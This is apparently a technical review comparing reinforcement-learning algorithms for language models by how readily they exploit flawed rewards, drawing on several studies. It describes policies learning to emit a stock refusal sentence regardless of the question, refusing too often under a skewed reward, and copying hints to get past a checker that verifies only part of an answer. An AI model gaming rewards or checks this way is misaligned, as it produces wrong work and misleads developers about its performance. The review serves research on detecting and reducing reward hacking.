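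An experiment in the RLOO study shows that KL divergence from the starting model tracks exploitation poorly. Ahmadian and colleagues trained RLOO and RAFT with several strengths of the KL penalty. With a weak penalty, the two methods ended equally far from the starting model, but RLOO had the higher reward. With stronger penalties, RAFT moved further away than RLOO and still had a lower reward. A large KL divergence may therefore reflect inefficient learning rather than exploitation.

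A better trade-off between training reward and KL isn't evidence of robustness either. Wu and colleagues found that their pairwise method, which needs no critic, earned more reward than PPO at a given KL. This is an advantage in optimisation, and they also report better answers. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty improved the same trade-off without improving the gold reward.

### A reward for one refusal phrase

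*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) measured hacking directly and compared three critic-free algorithms. The study trained Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. It did not test PPO or REINFORCE++.

Their main measure is the reward hacking rate, the share of a trained policy's answers that a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classifies as hacking. This judge is given the image, the question, its risk label and a reference answer. It is instructed to count stock phrases and answers that ignore the question as hacking, and to count refusals only when they are needless.

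Some of these failures may have existed before reinforcement learning. The "newly rewarded failure rate" is therefore the share of hacks among only those new answers that get a higher training reward than the old answer to the same prompt. If it exceeds the overall hacking rate, the gains in reward are concentrated on bad answers. Yao and colleagues found this in several GRPO runs. The judge also scores the old and new answers from 0 to 10. The average change in score is the "reward-oracle gap", and the share of answers that got worse is the "worse rate".

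The comparison of algorithms used a reward that was designed to be exploited. One exact refusal sentence earned +5 whatever the question, and every other answer earned −1, according to the main text. The appendix adds two important details. Answers containing "sorry" or "cannot" without the exact sentence earned +1, and answers longer than 15 words lost half a point for every five extra words. The policies were trained for two passes over 500 prompts, with eight answers per prompt.

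| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% at all sizes | | |
| RLOO | 67–68% at all sizes | | |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

These are hacking rates. RLOO also did the most damage on harmless questions, where 86.1% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers were worse than before. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when the reward is unreliable and advise against RLOO.

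The experiment does not fully support this advice. RLOO also reached a high training reward soonest and GRPO latest, so after the same number of steps GRPO had optimised the reward less. All three algorithms were moving towards a policy that always gives the refusal sentence, and the KL coefficient of 0.04 was far too small for the penalty to outweigh a 6-point gain. GRPO might have reached the same hacking rate with more training. A comparison at equal training reward would show whether it was more robust or only slower.

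RLOO's hacking rate may be nearly constant because it had reached a ceiling. A policy that refuses everything hacks on the harmless questions but is often right on the risky ones, so its hacking rate should be close to the share of harmless questions in the test. The paper doesn't give this share, but if it was about two thirds, RLOO had collapsed into refusing everything at every model size, and so had the smallest DAPO model (own inference).

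DAPO's results also cast doubt on Yao and colleagues' explanation that group normalisation makes GRPO resistant to reward hacking. DAPO normalises in the same way, yet at 2 billion parameters it hacked as much as RLOO. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement with model size to its separate upper and lower clipping limits, but the settings they list for it include only one limit, 0.2. RLOO also differed from the other methods in its KL penalty, which it alone subtracted from the reward.

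### Rare high scores and near-ties

Hu and colleagues say group normalisation causes reward hacking, while Yao and colleagues say it slows hacking down. Both effects are possible because GRPO does not account for the absolute size of differences in reward. If seven of eight answers receive the same reward and the eighth receives a higher one, the eighth answer's advantage is 2.65 however large the difference is.

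The table compares a rare high score with a near-tie. For REINFORCE++, the group is one of 128 in a batch, and the rewards within each of the other 127 groups have a standard deviation of 1 (own calculation).

| Rewards of the eight answers | RLOO | GRPO | REINFORCE++, group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One +5, seven −1 | 6.00 | 2.65 | 5.19 |
| One 0.01 higher than the other seven | 0.01 | 2.65 | 0.01 |

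GRPO cuts the advantage of the rare high score to less than half of RLOO's. In the near-tie, it gives a meaningless difference an advantage 265 times as large as RLOO does. Batch-wide normalisation behaves like RLOO in both cases, since one unusual group hardly changes the standard deviation of a large batch. If damping extreme rewards protected GRPO, REINFORCE++ should have been nearly as vulnerable as RLOO in this test, unless its limits on reward size were tight enough to help.

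The smaller advantage doesn't by itself slow GRPO down. If every group contained only scores of +5 and −1, RLOO's advantages would be larger throughout, and an optimiser such as Adam largely cancels a common factor. GRPO's speed depends more on how much the refusal sentence counts relative to everything else the policy is learning, and the length penalty affects that relative weight.

A 100-word answer scores −9.5 under the full reward. A refusal sentence grouped with seven such answers gets an advantage of 14.5 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. In a group without the sentence, where four answers have 95 words and four have 105, the shorter ones get +0.57 under RLOO and +1 under GRPO. The sentence's advantage is therefore 25 times that of the shorter answers under RLOO, but less than three times under GRPO (own calculation). Trivial differences in length make up a much larger share of GRPO's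 updates, which could explain why it took longer to settle on the sentence.

Learned reward models can make both kinds of error. They may give an odd answer an abnormally high score, which harms RLOO more. A slight bias toward length may also determine the ranking of otherwise equal answers, which harms GRPO more. The stress test used an extreme version of the first error, so its ranking of the algorithms may not hold for a reward model with many small biases.

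Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that GRPO also amplifies outlier scores. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long one full of buzzwords and bold type scores 20. The mean score of the four answers is 9, so GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66.

The example shows a real problem, but it comes from subtracting the mean rather than dividing by the standard deviation. RLOO would give the same two answers advantages of −1.33 and +14.67, which have the same signs and ratio as in the example (own calculation). The good answer would also get a negative advantage with a perfect critic that predicted the average reward of 9.

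Pan and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how far each score can be trusted. Their reward model predicts a range of plausible rewards for an answer, and the width of the range gives an error variance $\sigma_i^2$. Subtracting the average error variance from the variance of the group's rewards leaves an estimate $s^2$ of the real variation in quality. The advantage, slightly rearranged, is

$$A_i = \frac{s\,(r_i - \bar r)}{s^2 + \sigma_i^2}.$$

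A high score with a wide range gets a small advantage. If the scores within a group differ by no more than the expected error, $s$ is close to zero and so are all the advantages, whereas GRPO would scale them up to full size (own derivation).

Systematic error is harder to catch this way. A reward model that learned from its training data to favor long answers may give them narrow ranges even when it overrates them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges may also become unreliable once the policy produces answers unlike those used to calibrate them.

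Pan and colleagues trained no policy in their experiments, so they did not test the abstract's claim that their method reduces reward hacking. They tested whether the reward model's uncertainty estimates identify its more reliable predictions. On the half of HelpSteer answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty, the model's predictions explained 54.3% of the variation in ratings. The best competing methods explained 52.7%, and a model without uncertainty estimates explained 35.7% on randomly chosen answers. Pan and colleagues leave the effect on RLHF to future work.

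### A checker that accepts wrong answers

Verifiable rewards can be exploited too if the checker checks only part of the answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) presents a small example in which every wrong answer the checker accepted could be counted. A model had to replace six digits according to a table of rules and write out the resulting 12 digits, but the checker checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer.

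They trained Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty. The results are averages over five runs, which all changed in the same direction.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the checker accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 56.2% | 97.8% |

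The whole run used only 320 sampled answers. Copying a hint is much easier than applying the rules, and the model had already learned to do it, so this test is close to a worst case. A second starting mixture gave the same pattern, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%.

GRPO was the only standard algorithm in the experiment, but another baseline probably would not have helped. A correct answer and a copied hint both earn a reward of 1, so GRPO, RLOO and both versions of REINFORCE++ give them the same advantage when they answer the same prompt in the same batch. A critic could give them different advantages at particular tokens, but the differences would depend on how likely the checker is to accept the answer, not on whether the answer is correct (own derivation).

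Moya and colleagues derive when hacks take over. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the directions in weight space that make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more probable. Write $\Delta$ for the difference $\bar s_H - \bar s_G$. Under exact gradients, hacks make up a growing share of the accepted answers whenever

$$q\,\lVert \Delta\rVert^2 + \Delta^\top(\bar s_G - \bar s_N)$$

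is positive, and only then. The first term is never negative and increases with $q$, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common. The second term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours hacks, and negative if it works against them. In a simplified simulation where two thirds of answers were accepted at the start, correctness kept rising when hacks made up 10% of those answers. At 30% it rose and then fell, much like the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' runs, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

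The paper also proves that no one can determine from training data alone whether hacking has occurred. Two worlds could have the same checker, with every accepted answer correct in one and some wrong in the other. Training would leave the same record of prompts, answers, verdicts, weights and gradients in both. No program that reads only this record can tell the worlds apart, and none can guarantee to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers. This also applies to GRPO's KL curve, because the KL divergence can be calculated from the record (own inference). A developer may still have good reasons to suspect an answer that merely repeats a hint, but those reasons rely on knowledge about the task that the checker doesn't supply.

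Moya and colleagues reversed the result by checking just a random quarter of the accepted answers for real correctness, about 72 per run. They used these audits to estimate which change in the weights would make hacks less likely, removed the part of that change that would also lower acceptance, and added the rest to GRPO's update. Correctness on new prompts then reached 95.2%. It ended about as high without the removal step, at 96.1%, so most of the improvement came from the audits.

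### Changing the reward or changing the algorithm

Yao and colleagues also kept GRPO fixed and varied the reward, so their results can be used to compare the effect of the algorithm with that of the reward. Their simplest reward scored responses only on whether the policy refused. On a risky prompt, refusing earned 3 points and answering lost 3. On a harmless prompt, answering earned 1.5 and refusing lost 1.5.

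A policy that can't tell whether a prompt is risky should refuse whenever the chance of risk is above one third, because a wrong answer to a risky prompt loses twice as many points as a needless refusal. In the training set, 36% of prompts were risky, so a policy that ignored the images would score higher by refusing everything than by answering everything. The reward also deducted 0.01 points per word. If an answer is 90 words longer than a refusal, refusing gives the higher expected reward from a 23% chance of risk (own calculation). Any algorithm that maximises this reward well will refuse too often.

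The second reward reduced these amounts and added as many as 3 points for sharing words with a reference answer. The third added a bonus for naming things visible in the image and a penalty for words found in neither the image description nor the reference. The table gives hacking rates with GRPO on prompts that were clearly harmless or clearly risky.

| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
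|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With reference answer and image keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

An extra check helps only if fooling it is harder than doing the task. Comparing answers with a reference lowered the hacking rate by 5 to 17 points. The image keywords raised it again at every size, probably because a policy can list objects without using them in its reasoning. On questions about charts, where a large model judged whether the answer fitted the image, adding visual evidence lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

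Switching from RLOO to GRPO in the stress test lowered the hacking rate by 14 to 20 points, about as much as the better reward did for the smaller models. The two reductions were measured with different rewards and test sets, so they don't show which change is more effective. But the algorithm's effect may be temporary, because the stress test's reward was pushing both RLOO and GRPO towards the same bad policy, whereas a better reward changes which policy scores highest.

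Experiments with learned reward models also suggest that exploitation depends on the reward. In Gao and colleagues' tests, larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward that PPO could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence.

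*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) kept PPO and retrained the reward model as the policy's answers moved away from those the reward model had been trained on. The win rate on summaries, measured with a separate gold reward model, rose from 59.6% to 71.7%. Changing only the KL term raised it to 67.5%, so the new reward model may account for about a third of the gain.

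Critic-free training also benefits from a better reward model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), GRPO without regularisation usually improved only modestly on the starting model. The researchers repeated the whole process, including reward-model training, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found less hacking with the most accurate reward model. They also trained a smaller model on school mathematics, rewarding it for correct answers and formatting. Without regularisation, it focused on formatting and solved fewer problems.
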